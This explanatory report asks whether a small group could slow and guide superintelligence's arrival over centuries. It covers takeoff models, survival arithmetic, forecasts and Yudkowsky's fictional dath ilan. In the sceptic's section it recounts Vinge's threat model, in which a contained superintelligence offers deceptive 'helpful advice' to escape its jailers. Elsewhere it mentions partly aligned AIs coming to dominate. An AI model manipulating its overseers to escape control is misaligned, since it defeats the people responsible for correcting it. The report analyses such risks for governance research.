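# Could a small group guide the arrival of superintelligence over centuries?

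## What guiding superintelligence over centuries would require

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence that would outperform the best human experts at virtually every mental task. Some writers think that if people build it at all, a small group of careful people should guide its arrival slowly, perhaps over centuries. Others find this implausible because it seems to ignore the rivals, leaks, politics, deaths of founders and mistakes that make up most of history.

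Definitions of superintelligence vary in strictness. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1997), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects, even though they can do things no individual could. In the press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, requires only that the AI outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The stricter definition applies below.

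The idea of an "intelligence explosion" goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities could design still better machines, and an explosion would follow. Vinge took up Good's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and gave the event its popular name. Here, a technological singularity means a period in which machines improve machines so fast that people can no longer foresee or steer events.

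Neither man recommended waiting. Good opened his abstract by claiming that human survival depends on the "early construction" of such a machine, though he also wanted it "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, admitted that he would be more comfortable watching these events from a thousand years away than from twenty, but he did not think anyone would have that choice.

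Takeoff is the period from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and an intelligence explosion is a takeoff driven by AI doing the research that improves AI. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, lists his three takeoff speeds as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years), and slow (decades or centuries).

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that these intentions may belong to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. This matters here because an AI perfectly aligned with a small group would pursue the group's aims even if they were bad. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI.

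*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton, Bostrom's own term, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine would qualify. A moral code could also qualify if everyone adopted it and it enforced itself.

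### The claim

In a guided transition, a small group deliberately sets the pace and steps by which superintelligence arrives. This report examines whether such a group and its successors could control that pace for centuries and then bring the process to a good end. The group, which might be a committee, a company's leadership, or an agency, is small relative to the world whose future it decides. It need not be a full singleton, because it could leave matters such as taxes and borders to others, but it needs nearly a singleton's power to control who builds superintelligence and stop challengers.

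Bostrom's model of takeoff makes "pace" more exact:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

How fast a system gets smarter depends on optimisation power, the effort that goes into improving it, and recalcitrance, how hard it is to improve. A takeoff might be slow because recalcitrance is high, without anyone guiding it. To guide the transition, a group would have to slow it by limiting the effort. That gets harder at the point Bostrom calls crossover, where the system's own work becomes the main source of further improvement. A group that had limited only human researchers would by then control little of the effort. It would also have to limit the AI's research, either by controlling the compute or by having already solved alignment.

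Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that an intelligence explosion would force decisions much faster than human institutions can handle, on matters such as the rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space. By default there would be no time for long deliberation or trial and error. A slower, guided transition would allow time for both.

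What a delay requires depends on how long it must last, so success at one timescale is weak evidence about a much longer one. A company that stops training its models for six weeks has the same staff and owners at the end as at the start, and mostly the same rivals, so its success is evidence that it had the nerve to resist commercial pressure. A slowdown of ten years has to outlast elections and several generations of chips, and it almost certainly needs governments to take part. Over three centuries, everyone who remembers the original reasons dies, and so do the people they taught. Some of the states that made the arrangement may be gone too.

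Some proposals don't specify a duration. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The letter, reprinted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, would keep the ban until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and controllably, along with strong public support. The ban could last five years or be permanent, depending on when, or whether, those conditions are met.

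### The sceptic's argument

The case against a transition guided over centuries runs roughly like this:

1. The plan needs several conditions to hold together: nobody outside the group builds superintelligence first, the group keeps its authority, and its successors keep its purpose.
2. These conditions must hold in every year of the span, because one superintelligence outside the group's control can end the plan.
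3. Over centuries, real societies supply wars, defectors, leaks, disputed successions and mistakes, and any of these can break a condition.
4. So somewhere along the way a condition fails, and the group loses control of the pace.

Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings so much economic, military and even artistic advantage that laws or customs against such advances merely ensure that "someone else will get them first". He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. This is a good argument from incentives, but he mentioned only fictional bans and did not examine any real attempt to hold a technology back.

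Vinge also warned that the machine itself could defect. He compared it to a person locked in a house who thinks a million times faster than the jailers outside. Within a few years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. If he is right, keeping a superintelligence under guard while the group deliberates exposes the group to danger from inside as well as outside. A group that stops short of building one avoids this problem but still has all the others.

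A more general version of the sceptic's worry appears in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* by Koichi Takahashi (2018), a researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN. Takahashi assumes that technology spreads at a constant rate, so that others share any invention after a while, and that temporary imbalances of power even out. On those assumptions, every monopoly on a technique eventually ends. But he adopts them to keep the analysis manageable, and much of the dispute is about whether they hold for AI over the relevant period.

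The argument also moves rather quickly from "any of these things can happen" to "one of them will". Whether that step is sound depends on how often such things happen and how long the arrangement has to last.

### The strongest reply

A defender of the plan can grant that history is full of accidents and still answer:

1. To stop others building superintelligence, a group does not have to govern the world. It has to hold the few inputs that no builder can do without, of which advanced chips are the likeliest.
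2. A small group with enough backing can hold a few bottlenecks.
3. A group that holds them early can use its position to make later challenges rarer.
4. So most of the danger falls in the early years, and an arrangement that survives them may last for centuries.

Small groups have steered much larger ones before. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* describes how Portuguese captains used gunpowder artillery and ocean navigation to take control of maritime chokepoints in regions with far more people and resources than Portugal. Norman knights, with a smaller advantage in equipment and organisation, came to dominate richer and more populous societies. The analogy is weaker than it looks, though, because the Portuguese used their advantage to the full. The guides of a slow transition would have to hold back from using theirs for generations, while everyone around them could see how valuable it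 was.

Chips may not remain such a tight bottleneck. Bengio and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency by the computational resources an algorithm uses to learn from data. If researchers keep improving it, a system of a given ability will need less hardware, and a monopoly on chips will offer less protection each year. The defender will then have to control ideas as well as factories, and ideas are much harder to track and restrict.

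Some theoretical work supports the claim that early control reinforces itself. Takahashi assumes that imbalances fade, but he allows for what he calls a frozen accident, in which an agent that gains a lead by chance might make it permanent before the others catch up. Bostrom goes further and says that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable". Both statements are heavily conditional. Bostrom's depends on surveillance, mind control and other security technologies becoming good enough to prevent any internal challenge. Takahashi thinks that one route to such dominance, seizing most of the world's computing resources, would require many stringent conditions. Early control could therefore become permanent, but neither author estimates how likely that is.

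Vinge argued that nobody can prevent the singularity, but he left room for guiding it. He wrote that "we are the initiators" and are free to set the initial conditions, much as a small push starts a large avalanche. He conceded that it may not be clear which push is the right one.

### Four tests

Four tests apply to every case that follows. They are a device made for this purpose and do not come from the literature.

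- Exclusion asks whether anyone outside the group could build superintelligence first. A covert project, meaning an AI programme hidden from the inspectors of an agreement, counts as a failure here.
- Endurance asks whether the arrangement lasts as long as it needs to.
- Fidelity asks whether the guides and their successors keep to the purpose. Value drift, a gradual change in what a group is trying to achieve, can defeat a plan without any outside enemy.
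- Progress asks whether the time gained solves the problem, so that the process can end.

An arrangement can meet some of these requirements and not others, and some of them conflict. The powers that help a group exclude rivals and endure also protect it if it goes bad. Bostrom lists what normally limits the damage a bad state can do: competitors overtake it, neighbours intervene, people emigrate, and better ideas arrive from abroad. None of these checks works under a bad singleton. The result could be lock-in, where an institution or a set of values can persist for an extremely long time.

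The need for progress is easy to overlook because a plan that buys time looks successful until the time runs out. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* describes a fairly favourable scenario, with informative experiments on near-human AI, growing control over superhuman systems and working defences against runaway ones. Even so, nobody ever fully solves alignment, and groups of powerful, partly aligned AIs end up dominating the solar system. The scenario doesn't prove anything about what will happen, but it illustrates how people could gain time and still fail to solve alignment.

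### The arithmetic of endurance

Endurance is the one test that allows a simple calculation. If an arrangement has the same chance h of collapsing each year, it survives one year with probability 1 − h and T years with probability (1 − h)^T.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Survives 10 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 74% |
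| 0.035% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% |

A 1% yearly risk of collapse is tolerable for a ten-year slowdown but far too high for a plan lasting three centuries. To have a 90% chance of lasting 300 years, the arrangement needs a yearly risk of about 0.035%, or roughly one collapse every 2,850 years.

The sceptic's list of dangers fits into the same calculation, because separate risks add up. If wars, defectors, leaks, successions and mistakes each had a 0.2% yearly chance of wrecking the plan, an arrangement facing all five would again have about a 5% chance of lasting 300 years, compared with 55% if it faced only one.

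The formula assumes that the hazard is constant and that the years are independent. Neither is realistic. A war in one year makes a coup or a leak more likely in the next, so bad years cluster. Nobody knows the true value of h either, though this uncertainty helps the defender a little. Someone who thinks 1% and 0.1% equally likely should average the two survival probabilities, which gives about 39% over 300 years. Putting the average hazard, 0.55%, into the formula gives only 19%.

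A falling hazard helps the defender far more. When the hazard varies from year to year, the chance of survival is the product (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_T). If the hazard starts at 1% a year and halves every fifty years, the arrangement has a 49% chance of lasting three centuries, against 5% at a constant 1%. Its chance of lasting forever is about 48%, since nearly all the risk comes early. If the hazard halves every ten years, the chance of lasting three centuries rises to 86%. Under a constant hazard, however small, the chance of survival eventually approaches zero. These figures quantify the reply's claim about early control. One proposed way to make the hazard fall is to have the arrangement guarded by an AI that does not age or quarrel over the succession.

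The annual risk could just as well rise, if chips get cheaper and the necessary knowledge spreads. If the risk starts at 0.1% a year and doubles every fifty years, an arrangement has about a 1% chance of lasting 300 years, compared with 74% if the risk stays at 0.1%.

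## How fast AI would advance if nobody slowed it

How much a group would have to slow AI depends on how fast it would advance otherwise. If superintelligence is three years away, a three-century plan has to slow its arrival a hundredfold. If it is two centuries away anyway, the group could do almost nothing and still appear to succeed. Published estimates are uncertain enough that something close to either is possible. Much of the uncertainty is about whether AI that does AI research will keep accelerating its own progress or run out of easy improvements.

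### The feedback loop

AI companies already use AI to do AI research. A model writes code, runs experiments and suggests changes, and some of those changes make the next model more capable or cheaper to run. The company then uses the next model for the same research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) concentrate on software because a company can deploy a better model almost at once, while better chips need years of manufacturing and construction.

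AI could make the research workforce much larger. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a working day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. If that estimate is off by up to a factor of ten either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people frontier companies employ. This assumes that the AI matches expert researchers and costs no more to run than today's models.

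More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because ideas get harder to find. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, people have needed far more research labour to maintain the same rate of improvement. So the pace of AI progress depends on whether AI research effort grows faster than the remaining problems get harder.

### Returns to research

Economists use r for the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. "Quality" usually means algorithmic efficiency, so each doubling of quality halves the compute needed for a given level of performance.

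Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of hardware stays fixed. Research effort per month then rises in step with software quality. To double quality again, the total effort to date has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), but the AI workforce is now twice as productive as it was one doubling earlier. So:

time for each doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the previous doubling

If the first doubling takes six months, the model gives these totals:

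| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 27 years | 550 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3 years | 4 years |

Ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold, and twenty improve it about a millionfold. At r = 0.7, the first three doublings take about two years in total, but progress then slows so much that the twentieth alone takes 140 years. At r = 1.2, infinitely many doublings fit into less than five years, so the model must stop describing reality before then.

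The best-known estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They compared growth in published papers with growth in software efficiency in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty is huge. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, and the widest of the three is 0.38 to 2.71. In the simple model above, ten doublings take about 17 months if r is 2.71 and more than 19,000 years if r is 0.38.

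Chan and colleagues average the central estimates and start from a doubling time of 4.5 months. Their version of the model separates the returns to adding researchers from the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. At that rate, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about a year and a half.

We have good reasons to distrust these inputs. Counting papers in one field misses ideas borrowed from another, such as a design feature of language models that came from image recognition. Compute also grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress credited to software may be due to hardware, which would make r look too high. Economists developed this kind of model for economies growing by a few percent a year, and nobody has tested it at the speeds in question.

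### What the simple model leaves out

The simple model ignores the compute that researchers need to run experiments. Ho and Whitfill guess, plausibly, that compute accounts for about two-thirds of what goes into AI research. They calculate that if AI multiplies the researchers while compute stays fixed, the effective r falls by two-thirds. That puts all their estimates below 1, too low for an explosion. Even the highest central estimate, 1.9, becomes about 0.63, at which ten doublings take roughly 55 years.

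Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. This reply holds if small experiments are informative. If useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, better algorithms don't ease the bottleneck, because they reduce the compute needed for both in proportion. Chan and colleagues call the evidence here mixed, which seems fair. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but the value of other improvements only becomes clear at large scale.

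AI progress could be fast even if compute limits it. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. At that pace, a decade of progress at today's rate would take four months.

Experiments and training also take time. A company has to design and train a model before that model can help build its successor. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it has a fixed minimum, capabilities cannot reach infinity by a particular date, however large the gain in each generation, but they could still grow faster than exponentially. Training runs can currently take three months or more, though developers can partly get around this delay by repeatedly improving one model after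 its main training.

Physical limits must eventually bring r below 1, but nobody knows how far away they are. Some parts of the software have little room left to improve. A program that already gets half the possible work out of a chip, for instance, can at most double its efficiency. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). AI might rapidly improve one of two components that a model needs, until the other accounts for nearly all the cost and progress stalls.

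These limits would affect a plan lasting centuries very differently. A minimum of three months per generation still allows 400 generations in a century. Low returns to research could slow progress much more, but the table's figure of 550 years assumes that hardware stops improving, and it is still improving. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that over the past decade compute per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, investment in compute by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by 3. Multiplying these and rounding down gives growth in effective compute of about tenfold a year. As long as hardware keeps improving and investment keeps growing, AI can keep improving even if the software loop is too weak to sustain itself.

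### Where measurement stands in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks their "time horizons", meaning the length of task they can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Chan and colleagues report that time horizons doubled about every seven months at first and have doubled about every three months since 2024. If the recent trend continues, they project that by mid-2028 AI systems will have a 50% chance of completing AI research projects that take skilled humans several months.

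That projection goes well beyond the data. METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and three months of full-time work is about five doublings beyond that. Five doublings would take 15 months at the recent rate and almost three years at the older rate. The difference hardly matters for a plan lasting centuries, though it matters a great deal to a company or a government.

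AI companies also report using AI more in their own work. Anthropic says that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also says that AI did 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with people supervising only at a high level, up from 1% in March. A chart from OpenAI, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from close to zero in February 2026 to about $600 by late August.

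Spending measures how much researchers use AI, which is only loosely related to how much they discover with it, and the evidence on discovery is weaker. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, with each further one percent taking very roughly 16 hours of human work. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version of the training process and a budget of up to $10,000, and they made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit, and on this task people had already found most of the easy improvements.

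Cunningham and colleagues make the most direct attempt to say whether the loop already sustains itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if human labour and compute stopped growing. Their condition has three parts, which multiply together:

return to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in AI capability from better algorithms > 1

The paper sets the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the last term it uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale on which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks. The paper has almost no direct evidence for the middle term, so it instead calculates the value required, which is that each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%.

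The available figures fall short of this threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 said Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that estimate is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points works out at only about 9% per point. Meeting the threshold would have taken a roughly ninefold gain.

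This is decent evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration over the period as a whole. It is weaker evidence about the last few months, because the benefit per point seems to be rising and an average doesn't show that. In a short note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and says that an extended and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out. The result also doesn't contradict the estimates of r above 1, which describe a future in which AI does all the research.

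On the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use, each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, so ten doublings would add about 45, nearly three times the gap between those two Claude models. Nobody knows how many points separate today's systems from superintelligence, or whether the index would still be meaningful at that level.

The loop might also speed up progress in some skills but not others. AI learns fastest where it can check its own work quickly, as in coding and mathematics, which are also the skills it needs to improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think that in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in these narrow skills than in all skills at once. A system with these skills might transform software but remain mediocre at negotiation, for example. It would not count as superintelligence in the sense used here, though it might help researchers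 build a superintelligence.

### What the forecasts predict

Forecasts of "advanced AI" often sound further apart than they are, because they concern different events. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, is among the fastest. In it, automated research leads to superintelligence within the year 2027. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to "autonomously build its own successor" will exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is about automation, and someone could accept it while expecting the successor to be only slightly better.

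In a METR pilot study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the yearly growth of effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records on short-range questions, gave it 8%. Both groups thought even this fairly modest acceleration was plausible but unlikely. They answered before most of the changes at the companies described above.

Forethought predicts that AI able to replace human researchers will probably bring a century of technological progress in under a decade. If the twentieth century had run at that speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. The forecast covers technology in general, much of which needs laboratories and factories, so the software loop alone could not produce all of this progress.

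Forecasters on the website Metaculus predict when someone will announce the first general AI system, which must pass a two-hour adversarial conversation test and other cognitive and robotics tests. In February 2025 their median answer was mid-2030. By July 2026 it had moved back more than two years, to October 2032, even though AI systems had improved quickly in that period. The change may have as much to do with the forecasters or the robotics requirement as with AI.

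Genewein and colleagues do not predict a date. They think human-level AI may come within a decade or less, but also that the current approach may reach its natural limits by the end of this decade. They define superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of people, which is a stricter standard than outperforming individual experts. They expect growth to flatten eventually into an S-shaped curve, but say nobody knows when. They also say that with trends this steep, small errors grow so fast that a median forecast may be of little use for making decisions.

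*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is at the slow end of the forecasts. They expect AI to matter about as much as earlier general-purpose technologies, with effects that unfold over decades. In their account, after a method is invented, firms still have to build products with it, and people and organisations have to change how they work, which they do slowly. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around electric motors.

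This argument is persuasive about the economy but less reassuring about superintelligence, because a laboratory could build a dangerous system long before most firms had learned to use its predecessors. Slow adoption does reduce the revenue that pays for larger models, and Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will exceed human abilities by so much. But a group trying to stop outsiders from building superintelligence needs to know when someone could build it, and it can't work that out from slow adoption alone.

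### A slow transition that nobody guides

If the slow view is right, the transition may take many decades without anyone guiding it, so a long transition would not be evidence that guidance works. Ordinary obstacles can also slow AI. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Such opposition might delay AI, but it isn't a way to choose which steps come first or to judge when it is safe to continue.

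Slow progress would give people time to study alignment and correct mistakes, which helps with the test of progress, but it may well make exclusion harder. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even without further growth in investment, the compute cost of a fixed AI task would fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and under $1,000 in ten. If superintelligence takes fifty years to arrive, a great many people may by then be able to afford most of what it takes to build one. The guides would have to keep lowering the threshold at which they intervene and watch more and more people.

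If AI would advance fast, the group has few rivals to watch but has to act almost immediately. It also has to hold back, for generations, a process that would otherwise finish in a few years. AI 2040 Plan A, which proposes a slowdown of about ten years, and company leaders' calls to slow down are mainly responses to the possibility of such fast progress.

### The record of long-range forecasts

Neither view has much of a track record. Good thought someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and his prediction could still prove right.

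The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested expert forecasts more systematically, gathering predictions from 284 experts over about two decades for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average, the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple rules that extrapolated from the past. He later wrote that their accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. His superforecasters did much better, but mostly on questions that resolved within about a year.

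In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence on predictions of ten years or more and found little he could use. Most old forecasts were too vague to score or came without probabilities. Forecasting over decades may be possible, but people who claim they can do it rarely have a track record to point to.

A three-century plan needs forecasts thirty times as long as those. Its founders would have to guess which inputs will stay scarce and which states will still exist to enforce the rules. A sceptic who claims that such a plan faces a 1% yearly risk of collapse is also forecasting the distant future, but can at least draw on evidence of how long past institutions lasted. The founders could rely less on foresight by letting their successors revise the plan as they learn more, but this would also make the successors more likely to change its purpose.

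## Dath ilan, a fictional society that holds AI back for generations

Nobody has run a guided transition, and the fullest description of one is fiction. Dath ilan is an invented parallel Earth whose people cooperate far better than we do and hold AI back until they know how to build it safely. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, founded the discussion site LessWrong and is one of the best-known people to warn that advanced AI could kill everyone.

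Yudkowsky introduced dath ilan in an April Fools' Day post in which he claimed to be an average person from there who had woken up in Yudkowsky's body. He has since developed the setting in a question-and-answer post and several long stories, some with co-authors. Glowfic Wiki's *dath ilan*, a fan guide to these stories, warns that details of the setting changed over time.

### How the slowdown begins

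The story of the slowdown starts with the Keepers, a small order who train in careful reasoning far more rigorously than anyone else and look after dangerous knowledge. Yudkowsky and Ravid's *Dath Ilan* describes them as a counterbalance to the world government. For example, the woman who first thought of nuclear weapons told the Keepers before she told the government.

A few generations before the main stories, the highest Keeper calls a secret meeting of the Nine Legislators, who head the government. Soon afterwards, she and the Nine summon the 324 Representatives to a closed emergency assembly. She tells them that the universe is more dangerous than people had hoped, and that civilisation must put much of its effort into surviving.

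She wants the government to slow or halt work on several major technologies, and enforce this with far more electronic surveillance than anyone had ever considered allowing. She also wants about a fifth of all smart people, including those not yet born, to pretend to burn out or retire and then work on a secret project under maximum security.

She doesn't explain why. She could in principle tell the Representatives, but they don't yet have a way to stop the information from spreading, so telling them would add a noticeable risk. They have to decide whether to reorganise the world without knowing what the danger is.

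The highest Keeper then kills herself and destroys her own brain. This is a greater sacrifice there than here, because dath ilan freezes almost everyone who dies in the hope of reviving them later. The narrator says a sensible society would ignore such a gesture, since rewarding it would select for leaders willing to die. The Representatives take her more seriously anyway and adopt the plan. Presumably they reason that Keepers are sane, so a Keeper who does this must have seen something terrible. But her death is good evidence only that she was sincere, since a sincere person who was mistaken could have done the same.

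The authorities suppress further progress in computing until the project's researchers solve alignment. In the original April Fools' post, the narrator recalls that computing had stalled about ten years before he left, and he is fairly sure that dath ilan could have built faster chips. He also suspects that the authorities deliberately publicised the theory of self-modifying agents so that many people would check the ideas their AI developers were using. If so, they got outside criticism of the theory without telling the critics what it was for.

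### What Yudkowsky gives dath ilan

Each of the four tests is much easier for dath ilan than for Earth, because Yudkowsky gives it an advantage that Earth lacks.

| Advantage in the story | Test it helps with | Position on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| One world government and no rival state | Exclusion | Many states, several with their own AI companies |
| A public that accepts official secrets | Endurance | Journalists, courts and opposition parties that press for disclosure |
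| Experts who deserve the great trust they receive | Fidelity | No body of experts that nearly everyone trusts |
| A very able population that spares a fifth of its best minds | Progress | Companies that compete for the same researchers |

Yudkowsky and Ravid put dath ilan's average IQ at 143, after generations of government subsidies meant to raise it. Roughly one person in 500 on Earth scores that high. Dath ilan's schools also teach everyone economics and decision theory, the study of how to choose well.

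Fidelity depends on the weakest part of the design, the checks on those in power. Dath ilan has some safeguards against bad rulers, including an annual festival at which people rehearse overthrowing the government. But the public can't object to an AI policy it has never heard of. The Keepers and the government share the secret, so neither can appeal to the public against the other.

The Keepers also influence policy through prediction markets, where people bet on the results of a decision. One character admits that whatever the Keepers bet against mostly doesn't happen, and that corrupt Keepers could steer civilisation this way. They once bet against teaching ordinary children more computer science, explaining only that people would later vote that it had been a bad idea. The character trusts them anyway, and in the story he is probably right to, but a citizen living under corrupt Keepers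 would have seen much the same thing.

### Secrecy as a way of holding AI back

Dath ilan tries to keep people from getting the idea of superintelligence, whereas most plans to slow AI have to stop people who already know what they want to build. Someone who has never heard of superintelligence won't start a covert project to build one, and the authorities don't need a ban that would reveal where the danger lies. Restricting several technologies at once also makes it harder to guess which one they fear most.

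The method has to start early, and on Earth, Good's argument has been in print since 1965. Governments could still hide particular techniques or results, but rivals would know there was something to look for.

Even in dath ilan, the secret leaves traces. A character named Keltham eventually wonders why he knows no standard speculations about hypothetical superhuman agents, when so many people could have come up with them. The markets create another problem. If the Keepers bet on what they know, prices reveal some of it, but if they don't bet, people may invest in the research the Keepers want to stop. They choose to bet without explaining why, which works only as long as people are willing not to ask.

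The size of the project makes the secret even harder to keep. Suppose "smart" means the top 1% of dath ilan's one billion people. A fifth of that group is two million people. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the project in a given year, there would be about two exposures a year. Suppose a single exposure would end the project. Then each member's yearly chance of causing one could be no more than about one in six billion if the project is to stay within the 0.035% yearly risk calculated earlier for a 300-year plan.

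One exposure might not be enough, because the authorities could contain it and people who trust the Keepers might decide not to look into it. A smaller project would also be easier to keep secret. With 200 members, each could have about a 1 in 570,000 chance of exposing it each year for the same total risk. But 200 people would probably solve alignment more slowly than two million, so a group that relies on secrecy has to accept slower progress to last longer.

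### What the secret does to the people inside

Ozy Brennan's *dark ilan*, a comic story set in the same world, follows Vellam, a cheese inspector of average intelligence who keeps finding things out. He works out by himself that artificial general intelligence is possible. He keeps quiet for two years, then reports it because he would rather live in isolation than inspect more cheese. The authorities move him to the secret AI laboratory, where one in ten people arrived the same way.

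There he notices that the official reason for hiding history doesn't make sense. If the Keepers only wanted to hide how fast computers improve, they could have hidden the last century or two before the computer. They didn't need to hide whether people discovered fire before or after farming.

He takes this to a Keeper. Keepers swear never to lie, though they may mislead people with true statements. She says he is making assumptions and lacks evidence, but he realises she hasn't said he is wrong. Finally she tells him that the universe is full of unaligned superintelligences, some of which have made deals with humans. The Keepers hid history to stop anyone from contacting these superintelligences again. The danger of AI was a comparatively harmless secret that the Keepers also used as a test of character. Vellam passes and becomes a Keeper.

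Brennan treats much of this as comedy (cats turn out to be sapient and would rather humans didn't know), but also makes some serious criticisms of secrecy. Dath ilan teaches people to stop asking questions when someone in authority says the answer is dangerous. The same training would protect any secret, including one the Keepers kept for bad reasons. Vellam also believed he was an insider at the laboratory, but he knew only the cover story for something else. Researchers in his position can't judge whether their work serves its stated purpose.

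The arrangement also removes the public critics most likely to catch a mistake. Anyone curious enough to discover the secret and honest enough to report it goes to work for the Keepers in the laboratory. Over several generations this could weaken fidelity even if nobody were corrupt, because everyone who understood the policy would depend on the institution that ran it.

Vellam also finds the knowledge hard to bear. He had always assumed that wiser people had things under control, and now he finds that he is supposed to be one of them. A real group would have to pass this burden on to successors who had never chosen it.

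### Evidence from fiction

Brennan's story is no better as evidence than Yudkowsky's. Treating either one as evidence means drawing conclusions about the world from statements invented for a story, a fallacy that Yudkowsky himself named. LessWrong's *Generalization From Fictional Evidence* traces the term to a talk he gave in 2003 and an essay he published in 2007. MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing from Fictional Evidence*, reproduces a summary explaining that invented statements are not a representative sample of whatever one wants to understand.

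Dath ilan's hidden history shows how a useful plot device may look like a sensible policy. Within the story, hiding all the old books and closing the old cities looks like a security measure. It also helps the author write characters who, as Yudkowsky and Ravid note, travel to worse-run worlds with little idea of what such places are like and have to learn from experience. The premise also assumes what a sceptic doubts, that a society could coordinate this well. According to Glowfic Wiki, Yudkowsky first created dath ilan as a setting that had solved all its coordination problems.

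A character in the stories gives a 97% probability that dath ilan will eventually revive its frozen dead, and Yudkowsky has reportedly confirmed that he thinks such a world would solve alignment about 97% of the time. To have a 97% chance of lasting 300 years, an arrangement needs a yearly risk of collapse of about 0.01%, a hundredth of the 1% that a sceptic might propose. The stories don't show how anyone could keep the risk that low.

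Readers have also questioned whether reviving people would show that dath ilan had solved alignment. Dath ilan might learn to revive people without building a superintelligence. And since most traders in that market don't know about the danger from AI, the price may mainly reflect what the Keepers want people to believe.

Fiction can show what a plan takes for granted. To write a scene in which a small group of careful people asks for the power to slow AI down, an author must decide who can approve the request, what they may know, and why they should believe the group. Yudkowsky answers these questions in enough detail for readers to dispute his answers.

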